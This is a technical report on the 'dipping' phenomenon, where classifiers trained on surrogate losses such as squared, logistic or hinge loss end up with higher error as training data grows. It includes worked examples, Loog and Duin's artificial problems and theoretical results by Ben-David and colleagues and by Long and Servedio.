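# The Dipping Phenomenon: Classifiers Whose Error Rises with More Training Data

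## Background: training losses, error rates and learning curves

Classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort objects into classes. A classifier dips if, as its training set grows, its expected error rate on new objects falls to a minimum at some finite number of examples, then rises and never returns to that minimum, even with unlimited data. Dipping happens because training minimises a different quantity from the one people use to judge the classifier.

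### Scores, signs and mistakes

Suppose each object has a vector x of d measurements and a class label y, which is either +1 or −1. In a mail filter, x might hold word counts, and y = +1 might mean spam. Each pair (x, y) is an independent draw from an unknown probability distribution P. A learning method takes a training set of n such pairs and returns a rule for labeling new objects.

Such a rule usually takes the form of a real-valued score f(x) whose sign determines the predicted class. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + w₀. The boundary, where the score is zero, is a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, and each side of it is a half-space.

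The product y f(x), the margin, is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The error rate of a classifier is the probability that it labels a new example wrongly:

R01(f) = P(y f(x) ≤ 0).

The subscript refers to the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the error rate is the expected 0-1 loss. A score of exactly zero counts as a mistake for both classes, as in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012). Other measures exist for problems where one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, but *Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) calls the error rate the de facto standard.

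### Why training uses a stand-in

The obvious way to train a classifier is to choose the weights that make the fewest mistakes on the training set. One obstacle is that the number of mistakes is a step function of the weights. A slight shift in the boundary usually leaves every training point on the same side, so the count doesn't change. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) notes that the gradient is zero everywhere it exists. Gradient descent, the standard tool for fitting models, therefore has no direction to move in.

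The other obstacle is that finding the half-space that agrees with the most training examples is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Approximation does not help much in the worst case. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, proved that even when some half-space labels nearly all the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that beats coin-flipping by any fixed amount.

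He and Little's algorithm can solve small problems exactly. It takes on the order of N^(D+1) steps for N points with D features, and they report a worst case of 1.2 seconds for 150 points in three dimensions. But 1,000 points with 20 features would take on the order of 10^63 steps.

So practitioners replace the step with a smoother function φ of the margin and minimise the average of that. The result is the surrogate risk,

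Rφ(f) = E[φ(y f(x))],

and φ is the surrogate loss. Writing m for the margin y f(x), the three standard choices are:

- squared loss: φ(m) = (1 − m)²
- logistic loss: φ(m) = log₂(1 + e^(−m))
- hinge loss: φ(m) = max(0, 1 − m)

All three losses are convex, so with linear scores any local minimum of the training problem is also a global minimum. The values below show how much the losses differ on the same example.

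| Margin m | 0-1 loss | Squared | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (wrong, far from the boundary) | 1 | 121 | 14.4 | 11 |
| −1 (wrong) | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (right) | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 (right, far from the boundary) | 0 | 4 | 0.07 | 0 |

Each surrogate loss is at least as large as the 0-1 loss, so the average surrogate loss on the training set is an upper bound on the training error rate. But a classifier that makes very few mistakes can still have a huge surrogate loss if those mistakes lie far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The squared loss is also as large for an example that is right by a wide margin (m = 3) as for one that is plainly wrong (m = −1).

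### The classifiers in question

The nearest mean classifier averages the training vectors of each class and assigns a new object to the class with the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages. Raudys describes it as the simplest statistical classifier, suited to two spherical Gaussian classes of equal spread.

Fisher's linear discriminant fits a linear score f(x) to the labels y = ±1 by ordinary least squares and predicts the sign of the score. Since y² = 1, the squared difference between label and score equals (1 − y f(x))², so the fit minimises the squared loss over linear scores.

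Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by both classes. It estimates these parameters from the training set and assigns each point to the class that is more probable under the fitted model. The resulting boundary is a hyperplane. Quadratic discriminant analysis also gives each class its own covariance matrix, which makes the boundary a quadratic surface, such as an ellipse or a parabola in two dimensions.

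Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds between the classes is a linear function of x, and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Loog points out that this is equivalent to minimising the logistic loss over linear scores. The linear support vector machine minimises the hinge loss over linear scores, normally with a penalty on large weights. Examples with a margin of 1 or more add nothing to the hinge loss, so the boundary depends on the examples close to it or on the wrong side.

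Discriminant analysis maximises the likelihood, the joint probability that the fitted model assigns to the measurements and labels in the training data. The likelihood is not a function of the margin, but this report still counts it as a surrogate because it too is used in place of the error rate.

### What a method can reach in the limit

If we knew P, we could classify without training data by giving each x the label that is more probable at that x. This rule is called the Bayes classifier. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is the lowest that any classifier can achieve.

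The model class of a method is the limited set of classifiers it can return, such as all linear classifiers. The best-in-class classifier is the member with the lowest error rate. The surrogate optimum is the member with the lowest expected surrogate loss. Training tends toward the surrogate optimum as the data grow, because the average loss on the training set approaches the expected loss. The surrogate optimum and the best-in-class classifier need not be the same.

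The best linear classifier can make errors that the Bayes classifier avoids, as in this made-up problem with one measurement, x. In this problem, 30% of objects are at x = −1 with label −1, 50% are at x = 0 with label +1, and 20% are at x = 3 with label −1. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 at x = 0 and −1 elsewhere, so it makes no errors. A linear classifier can only set a threshold and choose which side to label +1. The best one sets the threshold between −1 and 0, labels everything to the right +1, and misclassifies the 20% of objects at x = 3.

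With unlimited data, least squares fits a score of roughly 0.045 − 0.149x, which is positive to the left of 0.3. This classifies the group at 3 correctly and the group at −1 incorrectly, for an error rate of 30%. In this example, the Bayes error is 0, the best-in-class error is 20%, and the error at the surrogate optimum is 30%.

A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the function that is optimal for the data under the training loss. For the squared loss, that function is the average label at each x. In the example, the averages are −1, +1 and −1 for the three groups, and no straight line passes through all three. A misspecified class can have a gap but does not always have one. If the third group is moved from x = 3 to x = 1, the class is still misspecified, but the least-squares line tilts the other way and makes the same mistakes as the best threshold.

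The word has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) call a set of classifiers correctly specified when it contains a first-best classifier, which is a condition on decisions and not on scores. The ideal boundary may be straight even when the average label, which always stays between −1 and +1, is far from linear in the input. Linear scores then contain the Bayes classifier but are still misspecified for the squared loss.

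Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, set out the usual way of splitting the difference between a classifier's error rate and the Bayes error into two terms. The estimation term is the classifier's error rate minus that of the best classifier in its class, and the approximation term is that best classifier's error rate minus the Bayes error. In the example above, least squares ends up with an estimation error of ten percentage points relative to the best threshold, even with infinite data. The names can be read to mean that more data will remove the estimation error and that only a richer class will remove the approximation error. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) makes the expectation about data explicit, stating that the estimation error of a correct algorithm vanishes as the training set grows.

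A learning method is consistent on a problem if its expected error rate tends to the Bayes error as n grows, and universally consistent if this holds for every distribution P. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels an object by a vote among the k most similar training examples, is universally consistent when k grows at a suitable rate. Many authors also use "consistent" in a weaker sense, for methods whose error tends to the best-in-class error. Least squares is consistent in neither sense in the example. The standard surrogate losses have a guarantee called classification calibration, but Ben-David and colleagues note that it is relevant only when the model class contains the Bayes predictor.

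### Learning curves and the role of luck

A learning curve plots error rate against the number of training examples. (Work on neural networks often gives the same name to a plot of error against training steps, which is a different thing.) Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, separate two versions. An individual curve follows one particular training set for each size n. The expected curve averages over training sets:

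R̄(n) = E[R01(A(Sₙ))],

where Sₙ is a random training set of n examples from P, A(Sₙ) is the classifier that the method A returns for it, and the expectation runs over all the training sets that P could produce. Unless something else is stated, "learning curve" means the expected one.

The distinction matters because an individual curve can rise by chance. Adding ten unrepresentative examples to a good training set of a hundred may well raise the error. The expected curve averages over all training sets of each size n, weighted by their probability, so its value at each n is a fixed number for a given problem and method. If that value is higher at 1,000 examples than at 100, someone who has not yet seen any data should expect a higher error with the larger set.

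In practice, researchers have to estimate learning curves because P is unknown. They draw a random training set of size n from the data they have, test the classifier on examples left out of training, repeat this with other draws and average the results. These averages still vary by chance. According to a formula that Loog gives, an error rate of 20% measured on 1,000 test examples has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a small bump in a plotted curve may well be noise.

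Most people expect the learning curve to fall with more training data. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) cites as an example the textbook *Pattern Classification*, by Duda, Hart and Stork, which states that the learning curve for real-world problems is monotone, meaning it never rises. The assumption is still common enough that Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) set out to test it in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of measured learning curves. It also matters in practice, because people extrapolate learning curves to decide how many examples to pay for.

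Expecting error to fall with more training data is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but consistency does not guarantee it. Bousquet and colleagues observe that a method's expected error can converge to the Bayes error and still rise from n to n + 1 training examples for infinitely many n. In 1996 Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi called a rule "smart" if its expected error never rises as the training set grows, under any distribution, and conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart. Pestov (2021) disproved the conjecture by constructing a rule that is both, in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*.

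A consistent method's error converges to the lowest achievable error, even if it rises at some points along the learning curve. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) distinguish dipping from peaking, a temporary rise in error that more data reverses. When a curve dips, the error converges to a higher value than the method had already reached with fewer examples.

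## The first demonstrations: discriminants that do best on a finite sample

The name comes from *The Dipping Phenomenon* (Loog and Duin, 2012), a short paper by two pattern recognition researchers at Delft University of Technology. The paper presents three artificial problems, two on a line and one in the plane, on each of which a standard classifier does better with some finite training set than with unlimited data. Researchers already knew about peaking, where the learning curve has a bump in it, but they still believed that a classifier would do its best with an infinite number of examples. Loog and Duin call this belief a false hope.

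### Three lobes on a line

In the simplest problem, each object has a single measurement. One class follows a Gaussian distribution, and the other follows an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one on each side of the first class. The two classes are equally common.

A linear classifier can place only one threshold on this line, and the best place is between the middle hump and one of the lobes. The classifier then gets most of the middle class and that lobe right, but misclassifies the whole of the other lobe, about a quarter of all objects.

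Loog and Duin explain the dip with the nearest mean classifier. On a very large training set, the average of the two-lobed class falls halfway between its lobes, practically on top of the average of the middle class. The boundary between these two averages cuts the middle class in half, and the error rate is 0.5, which is chance level. With only one training example from each class, the average of the two-lobed class is a single example in one of the lobes, so the boundary falls between that lobe and the middle class, close to where the best linear classifier would put it. An unlucky pair of examples can still give an error of about 0.5, but this is rare.

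The experiment used training sets of 2 to 4,096 examples and averaged the error over 1,000 repetitions. The nearest mean classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant and logistic regression all dipped, on a plot whose error axis runs from 0.30 to 0.48. The rise in error is too large to be due to chance, because an error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the average of 1,000 of them has a standard error of at most 0.016.

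### The nearest mean case by hand

The rise is easy to calculate for a specific version of the problem. Put class A at 1 and the two lobes of class B at 0 and 2, and give all three humps a standard deviation of s = 0.25. Suppose also that every training example lies exactly at the centre of its own hump. The only luck left is then in how many of the B examples come from each lobe. (The new objects that the classifier has to label keep their full spread.)

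Write mB for the average of the B examples. The average of class A is 1, so the boundary lies at (1 + mB)/2, which is |mB − 1|/2 away from the centre of A. An object of class A falls on the wrong side with probability Φ(−|mB − 1|/2s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Class A makes up half of all objects. One lobe of B, a quarter of all objects, is on the wrong side whatever happens. So

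error ≈ 1/4 + 1/2 · E[Φ(−|mB − 1| / 2s)].

The formula leaves out objects from the other B lobe that fall across the boundary. They add at most 0.006, and the figures below include them.

With one B example, mB is either 0 or 2. The boundary is two standard deviations from the centre of A, and the error rate is 0.267. The best possible threshold, at about 1.54 or its mirror image at 0.46, has an error rate of 0.266, so in this idealised version a single example of class B is enough to find a nearly perfect linear classifier. With four B examples there are three kinds of training set:

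| Split of the four B examples | Probability | mB | Distance from boundary to centre of A | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1/8 | 0 or 2 | 0.5 | 0.267 |
| 3 and 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.330 |
| 2 and 2 | 3/8 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

The average, weighted by probability, is 0.386. The lopsided training sets are the good ones, and they become rarer as the sample grows. For a large number k of B examples, mB is close to normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√k, and the expected error works out as

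error ≈ 1/2 − arctan(1 / (2s√k)) / 2π.

This gives 0.469 for a hundred B examples, 0.490 for a thousand, and 0.5 in the limit. The advantage over random guessing shrinks like 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as much data.

The simplifications affect some of these figures. If the training examples scatter around the centres of their humps, as they really would, the error with one example per class is 0.29 instead of 0.267. The rise in error is also not perfectly steady. Three B examples, which can't split evenly between two lobes, give a lower error (0.349) than two do (0.384). How fast the error rises depends heavily on the spread of the humps. By the formula, it reaches 0.375, halfway between 0.25 and 0.5, at about k = 1/(4s²), which is 4 examples for s = 0.25 and 100 for s = 0.05. The classifier deteriorates more slowly when the groups are compact and well separated, but its error ends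 up at the same level.

Loog and Duin stress that the perfect symmetry of their problem makes it easy to explain but is not necessary for dipping. The hand-worked version also dips without it. Suppose that 60% of class B is in the lobe at 0 and 40% in the lobe at 2. With unlimited data, mB is 0.8, the boundary is at 0.9, and the error rate is 0.37, which is clearly better than chance. With one B example at the centre of its lobe, the expected error is lower, at 0.26.

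In one dimension, if the training set has equally many examples of each class, Fisher's discriminant has the same boundary as the nearest mean classifier, so it needs no separate calculation. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the inputs and the average of the labels. With equal class sizes, the average label is 0, so the score is zero at the average input, which is halfway between the two class averages. For logistic regression, Loog and Duin say only that the explanation is similar.

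### A dip that comes later

On the three-lobe problem the smallest training set works best, so a sceptic could dismiss the effect as peculiar to training on two objects. Loog and Duin therefore also built a two-dimensional problem on which the nearest mean classifier improves before it gets worse. One class is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the other is a ring around it with a radius of 20 and noise of standard deviation 1. The classes are again equally common.

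With one example of each class, the boundary runs roughly halfway between the centre and a point on the ring. Only the third of the ring beyond that line is labelled correctly, and the overall error rate is about one third. As more ring examples are added, their average moves inward and the boundary follows. The error falls at first, because more of the ring is on the correct side and the boundary is still far from the Gaussian in the middle. It starts to rise when the boundary gets close enough to cut into the Gaussian.

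If d is the distance between the average of the ring examples and the centre, and the average of the middle class is exactly at the centre, the error rate is about

1/4 + arcsin(d/40)/2π + 1/2 · Φ(−d/2).

The middle term is the error from cutting off less than half of the ring, and the last term is the error on the Gaussian. With k ring examples, the typical distance d is 20/√k, which gives the following results.

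| Ring examples | Typical d | Share of ring mislabelled | Share of middle class mislabelled | Error rate at that d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 67% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 10 | 58% | 0% | 0.29 |
| 16 | 5 | 54% | 1% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2 | 52% | 16% | 0.34 |
| 400 | 1 | 51% | 31% | 0.41 |
| unlimited | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

In reality d varies from one training set to the next, and averages that land near the centre give a high error. The expected error therefore starts to rise earlier than in the table, at around seven ring examples. This fits the published curve, which is lowest at 16 training examples, or about eight per class. The error axis of that plot runs from 0.30 to 0.46.

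A wider ring moves the dip to a larger training set, and Loog and Duin conclude that they can put it anywhere along the learning curve. I think this is their most troubling result for anyone who extrapolates learning curves, because an error that has fallen steadily so far may still reach a minimum and then rise.

### A more flexible classifier

The last experiment uses quadratic discriminant analysis, which can set two thresholds on a line and so handles the hand-worked three-lobe problem much better than the linear classifiers do. With unlimited data, it fits a narrow Gaussian to class A and a wide one to class B, both centred at 1, and assigns everything between about 0.57 and 1.43 to A. Its error rate is then about 5%, against a Bayes error of 3%.

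So Loog and Duin changed the class distributions until quadratic discriminant analysis failed too. On their modified problem, a large sample puts the decision boundary close to the middle, where the error rate is near the worst case of slightly under 0.5. Smaller samples shift the boundary away from the middle, which lowers the error on average. The dip is shallower than the others, and the plot's error axis runs only from 0.39 to 0.46. They also had to regularise the covariance estimates moderately, because some training sets had only one example of a class and therefore no spread to measure. The results for the smallest training sets are therefore for a slightly modified method.

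### What counts as a dip

Loog and Duin define dipping by a "non-asymptotic, global minimum" in the learning curve. The lowest error must occur at a finite sample size, but the curve can otherwise have any shape. Viering and Loog describe a curve that may improve at first but eventually deteriorates and never recovers, even in the limit of infinite data. Yan and colleagues, who classified thousands of measured curves, summarise dipping as an error rate that worsens and does not recover. Formally, they require the error at some earlier training size to be lower than at the largest size measured.

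The three-lobe curve for the nearest mean classifier has its minimum at the smallest training set, so on a plot it looks like a rise rather than a dip. It still meets the 2012 definition, the formal criterion of Yan and colleagues, and Viering and Loog's definition, which says only that the curve *may* improve at first. But when Yan and colleagues review earlier work, they describe dipping as an error rate that "initially improves" and then increases, which fits the ring problem but not the three-lobe problem. This difference seems to matter little, because it depends on where the plot starts. Without any training examples one can only guess, which gives an error of 0.5 on these problems, so both curves would fall at first if they started at n = 0.

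The difference between a limit and a last measurement is more serious. Nobody can measure a learning curve at infinity, so Yan and colleagues have to treat the largest available training set as the end of the curve. They therefore count a temporary rise in error as dipping if the data run out before the error comes back down, and they miss any dipping that begins beyond the last measurement. They acknowledge that longer curves could change their conclusions, especially about dipping. A curve can also meet their criteria for both peaking and dipping if its error rises and then falls only part of the way back.

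Dipping differs from two other ways a learning curve can rise. The first, peaking, is temporary, and Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A brief prehistory of double descent*, trace it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues on least-squares classifiers. It typically occurs where the number of training examples is about equal to the number of measurements, and it can occur even if the model class is well specified. The three-lobe problem has only one measurement, and its error is still rising at a thousand examples. The second kind of rise affects learners evaluated on the same loss they were trained on, so a mismatch between the two losses can't explain it. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, proved that for linear models without an intercept, trained on the squared, absolute or hinge loss, there are distributions on which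 one more example raises the expected value of that loss, however large the training set already is. Chen, Loog and Krijthe (2023), in *Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves*, worked out the cause in two cases. In one, a straight line fits the data badly and the variance of its slope grows with the sample for a while. In the other, the expected absolute loss jumps just after every multiple of eleven examples and falls in between, and this pattern repeats forever. Loog and Viering note that the squared loss in such examples eventually recovers, unlike the error rate in a dip.

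### What Loog and Duin suspected

The 2012 paper offers conjectures, but no theorem, about when dipping occurs. Loog and Duin think it requires a classifier whose underlying model fits the problem poorly. They report that linear discriminant analysis, the perceptron (an early method for training linear classifiers) and the linear support vector machine can produce similar curves, and they ask how complex a classifier must be to be immune to dipping.

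They considered whether two classifiers might be immune to dipping: the k-nearest-neighbour method and the Parzen classifier, which estimates each class's density by placing a small bump, or kernel, on every training example. They looked for an example of dipping with either method but found none, though they would not be surprised if a Parzen classifier with a fixed kernel width could dip.

The failed search is weak evidence of immunity. The nearest-neighbour method is universally consistent when k grows suitably with the training set, so in that case it cannot dip. With a fixed k this argument is not available, and for k = 1 a small made-up problem is enough to produce a dip. Let 90% of objects lie in a short interval near 0 and always have the label +1. The other 10% lie in a short interval near 1, and each of them has the label +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. For the single-nearest-neighbour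 rule trained on n examples, this gives

error = 0.36 · 0.1ⁿ + 0.048 − 0.008 · 0.9ⁿ.

The error is 7.7% with one training example, falls to its minimum of 4.25% with three, and then rises to 4.8%. A small training set usually contains nothing from the noisy group, so the rule labels objects in that group +1, which is the best guess. A larger set contains noisy examples, and the rule copies their labels.

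Loog and Duin also suspect that dipping may occur even when the model class contains the ideal boundary, because the training procedure can fail to find it. Their example is Fisher's discriminant, which does not always separate two classes that a straight line could separate perfectly. They attribute this failure to the surrogate loss, which they consider a poor approximation to the 0-1 loss. They speculate that because of it "anything" might happen, so every classifier would dip on some pathological data set, but add that this can't be quite right because universally consistent classifiers exist.

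They leave open whether dipping occurs on any real-world problem, since all three of their problems are artificial. They also leave open whether practitioners should tune the size of the training set, using cross-validation to decide how many of the available examples to train on.

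## Why the fitted classifier moves away from the one with fewest errors

Loog and Duin suspected that the surrogate loss causes dipping but did not work out how. The effect is easiest to see with unlimited data, because the fitted classifier then depends only on the distribution, the model class and the loss.

### Where training ends up

With more training data, the fitted classifier approaches the one that minimizes the expected surrogate loss, even if the model is wrong, as long as the average training loss approaches the expected loss evenly enough across the model class.

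For likelihood, the classic reference is White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. Suppose the data have density p and the model offers a family of densities g. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the g that minimises

D(p‖g) = E[log p] − E[log g],

where the expectations are over p. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy. Its first term does not involve g, so making the data as probable as possible under g is the same as making the divergence as small as possible. If the family contains p, the divergence reaches zero and the estimate tends to the truth. If it doesn't, the estimate usually still settles down, but on a wrong model. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's book on the subject, explains that "consistency" then means only convergence to the best approximation in relative entropy.

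The density that best approximates the true one in relative entropy can still give a poorly placed decision boundary. The line with the lowest expected squared loss or hinge loss can also be poorly placed.

### Counting mistakes and weighing them

A mistake just over the boundary adds as much to the error rate as one a mile away. No useful convex loss can treat the two alike. If φ is convex and slopes downward at zero, it lies above its tangent there:

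φ(m) ≥ φ(0) + φ′(0)m.

For negative margins, the right-hand side grows in proportion to |m|, so the loss on a misclassified point increases without limit as the point moves away from the boundary.

The effect on the fit is like that of weights on a seesaw. At the surrogate optimum for linear scores, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each weight is zero, so (if φ is differentiable)

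E[φ′(y f(x)) · y x] = 0.

Each point contributes its position x, multiplied by a factor that depends on its margin. Under the hinge loss, this factor has the same size for every point with a margin below 1, so among these points, one at x = 100 has a hundred times as much effect on the slope as one at x = 1.

This explains why several different classifiers failed on Loog and Duin's three-lobe problem. The two classes there are equally common and have the same average, μ. For any linear score f, the average margin is therefore

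½ f(μ) − ½ f(μ) = 0.

By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of a convex function is at least the function of the expected value, so the expected loss of every linear score is at least φ(0). A score of zero everywhere achieves φ(0), so no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than this score, which does not distinguish the classes. Yet a well-placed threshold would classify about 73% of objects correctly in the version with s = 0.25. For the squared and logistic losses, which are strictly convex, the zero score is the only optimum. For the hinge loss, constant scores between −1 and 1 are also optimal, but they are no better than guessing.

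### Points far on the right side

A further problem is that squared loss also grows when a point is too far on the correct side. For example, suppose five points on a line are at −1 with label −1, one is at 1 with label +1, and five are at 100 with label +1. A threshold at 0 classifies them all correctly.

The average position is 496/11 ≈ 45.1 and the average label is 1/11. The least-squares slope is the covariance of position and label divided by the variance of position, which gives

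f(x) ≈ 0.0167x − 0.661.

The score at 1 is −0.64, so least squares gets that point wrong. Its boundary is at about 39.6. Here is what the alternatives would cost, in total squared loss:

| Line | Five points at −1 | One point at 1 | Five points at 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 0.0167x − 0.661 | 0.52 | 2.70 | 0.0002 | 3.22 |
| 0.0103(x − 1), boundary exactly at 1 | 4.80 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 5.80 |
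| f(x) = x, boundary at 0 | 0 | 0 | 49,005 | 49,005 |

The line f(x) = x has the ideal score at both −1 and 1, but it gives the far points a score of 100, when the score that minimizes squared loss there is 1. The middle line's total squared loss of 5.80 is the lowest for any line with its boundary at 1 or to the left of it, so any line that classifies all eleven points correctly has a total above 5.80. The five far points are the easiest to classify, but they cause the mistake by forcing the line to be nearly flat. A nearly flat line gives −1 and 1 almost the same score, close to the average label of the six points there, −2/3.

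A far group much closer than 100 causes the same mistake. If the group is at position t, the least-squares score at 1 has the wrong sign whenever t exceeds 1 + √6, or about 3.45.

One far point can do much more harm than this. Suppose 50 points lie at −1 with label −1, 49 lie at 1 with label +1, and one lies at 1,000 with label +1. The labels average to zero, so the boundary lies at the average position, 9.99, and all 49 points at 1 are on the wrong side. The far point raises the error rate from 0 to 49%, even though it is correctly labelled and lies on the correct side of the ideal boundary.

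Hinge loss works on both data sets, because f(x) = x gives every point a margin of at least 1 and so a total loss of zero. But this does not show that avoiding squared loss is enough to prevent dipping in general.

### A problem that defeats every convex loss

Ben-David and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional problem on which a different choice of convex loss does not help. It has four groups of points, with 0 < v < ½ and a small distance M:

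| Position | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | v/2 |
| −M | −1 | (1 − v)/2 |
| M | +1 | (1 − v)/2 |
| 1 | −1 | v/2 |

Most points lie close to zero, with positive labels on the right and negative labels on the left. A few lie further out and have the opposite labels. The best linear classifier has its threshold at zero and predicts positive on the right. It misclassifies only the points further out, so its error rate is v, the fraction of points that lie there.

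Let the score be f(x) = wx + w₀. The margins of the two outer groups are −w + w₀ and −w − w₀, and those of the two inner groups are Mw + w₀ and Mw − w₀. Changing the sign of w₀ only swaps the margins within each pair, so the expected loss is the same for w₀ and −w₀. Since it is also convex, its value at w₀ = 0, halfway between them, is no higher. The intercept can therefore be 0, which leaves a function of the slope alone:

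R(w) = v φ(−w) + (1 − v) φ(Mw).

Its derivative at w = 0 is

R′(0) = φ′(0) · [(1 − v)M − v].

A sensible loss falls as the margin passes through zero, so φ′(0) is negative. If M is smaller than v/(1 − v), the bracket is negative too, and R′(0) is positive. Since R is convex and rising at zero, its minimum lies to the left of zero, so the fitted slope w is negative. The fitted classifier then labels the right side − and the left side +. It gets the outer points right and all the inner ones wrong, for an error rate of 1 − v.

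With v = 0.1 and M = 0.05, the best error rate is 0.1 and the fitted one is 0.9. The three standard losses all end up with the wrong sign:

| Loss | Fitted slope | Expected loss there | Expected loss at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 | 0.945 | 2.1 |
| Squared | −0.54 | 0.970 | 44.1 |
| Logistic | −1.20 | 0.978 | 3.29 |

The last column is for a classifier in the right direction, scaled so that the inner points have a margin of 1. Its error rate is one ninth that of the fitted classifiers, but its expected loss is more than twice as high under every loss. Giving every point a score of zero results in an expected loss of 1 under each loss.

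The bracket in R′(0) is the average of y·x over the whole data set. The inner points contribute 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 in one direction, and the outer points contribute 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in the other. The sign of the fitted slope depends on each group's share times its distance, so the outer 10% of points determine it, even though the error rate depends only on the shares. Because φ enters only through the sign of φ′(0), no choice of convex curve can change the result.

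Since v can be as small as one likes, provided M shrinks with it, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that no guarantee below 100% is possible. However low the error rate of the best linear classifier, the error rate of the surrogate optimum can come arbitrarily close to 1. (It does not reach 1 in this construction, where it is always 1 − v.)

### How much a margin helps

The counterexample needs inner points that are much closer to the boundary than the outer ones. Ben-David and colleagues therefore asked what happens if a good classifier exists that also keeps most points away from its boundary. They assume that all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and that some linear score with weights of length at most B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction v of the data. The points that meet this margin are at least 1/B from the boundary, so a larger B allows them to be closer to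 it.

For the hinge loss, a short argument gives an upper bound on the error rate of the surrogate optimum. The good classifier has no hinge loss on points with a margin of 1 or more. If its scores stay between −B and B, its loss on the remaining fraction v is at most B + 1. Its expected hinge loss is therefore at most (B + 1)v, and the surrogate optimum's can't be higher. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the error rate of the surrogate optimum is also at most (B + 1)v.

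They also proved that no convex loss can do much better. For every such loss, the worst-case error is at least

min{ v(B + 1)/2, 1/2 },

so the hinge guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible as long as it is below 1. If 1% of points violate the margin and B = 10, the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 11%, and every convex loss has a worst case of at least 5.5%. The four-group problem above has v = 0.1 and B = 20. The hinge bound there is 2.1, which is no guarantee at all.

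The lower bound comes from a different kind of failure. Suppose 94% of the points are at 0.1 with label +1, 5% are at −0.1 with label −1, and a stray 1% are at −1 with label +1. A threshold at zero misclassifies only the stray points, so its error rate is 1%. But giving the other two groups a margin of 1 requires a slope of 10, which gives each stray point a hinge loss of 11 and makes the expected loss 0.11. A constant score of 1 misclassifies the 5% group at a loss of 2 per point, for an expected loss of 0.10, which is the minimum. The fitted classifier therefore labels every point +1, and its error rate is 5%, five times that of the best classifier.

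Losses that rise more steeply have worse guarantees. For the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², the worst-case error is at least min{v(B − 1)²/128, 1/8}, which grows with the square of B. For the exponential loss e^(−m), which the boosting method AdaBoost minimises, the bound grows exponentially. The published bound contains e^B, but the paper's general inequality gives e^((B−1)/4) for this loss, a quarter of the printed exponential rate. The bound for the logistic loss grows only linearly, like the hinge bound.

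The constants are too small for these results to serve as a ranking of the losses for everyday use. The squared-hinge bound exceeds the hinge guarantee only when B is above about 131, and the corrected exponential bound exceeds it only when B is above about 24. Below those values, the bounds don't establish that the corresponding loss is worse than the hinge loss.

### Labels flipped at random

In the four-group problem, the troublesome points all lie at the edges, with their labels reversed. An earlier result does not need such contrived errors. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, start from data that a linear classifier separates perfectly and flip each label with the same probability η, below one half. The original label remains the more probable one at every x, so that linear classifier is still the Bayes classifier, with an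 error rate of η.

They study boosting, which combines many simple rules into a weighted vote. This vote is a linear classifier whose inputs are the rules' outputs. Their theorem applies to every convex loss that has a continuous derivative, never increases, slopes downward at zero and tends to zero for large margins. For every such loss and every noise rate, there is a data set of four examples on which the classifier that minimizes the loss gets half of the original examples wrong.

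All four examples have label +1 before the noise, and the score has no constant term:

- one at (1, 0), the "large margin" example
- two at (γ, −γ), the "penalizers"
- one at (γ, 5γ), the "puller"

Here γ is a small positive number. The weights (1, 0) classify all four examples correctly. With noise, however, the example (1, 0) sometimes appears with label −1, and a large first weight then produces a very large loss. The first weight therefore stays moderate, which leaves the other three examples with tiny margins. Each unit added to the second weight raises the puller's margin by 5γ and lowers each of the two penalizers' margins by only γ. The second weight therefore keeps rising even after the penalizers are misclassified.

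For the logistic loss with 10% noise and γ = 0.05, the optimal weights are about (2.9, 3.5). These give both penalizers a score of −0.03, so the classifier mislabels them. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, because it has a corner, but the hinge loss fails on the same data too, with weights (1, 3.8). With a constant term, the classifier could avoid these errors by labeling everything +1. Adding a mirror image of each example, with position and label both reversed, prevents this, by the same symmetry argument as in the four-group problem.

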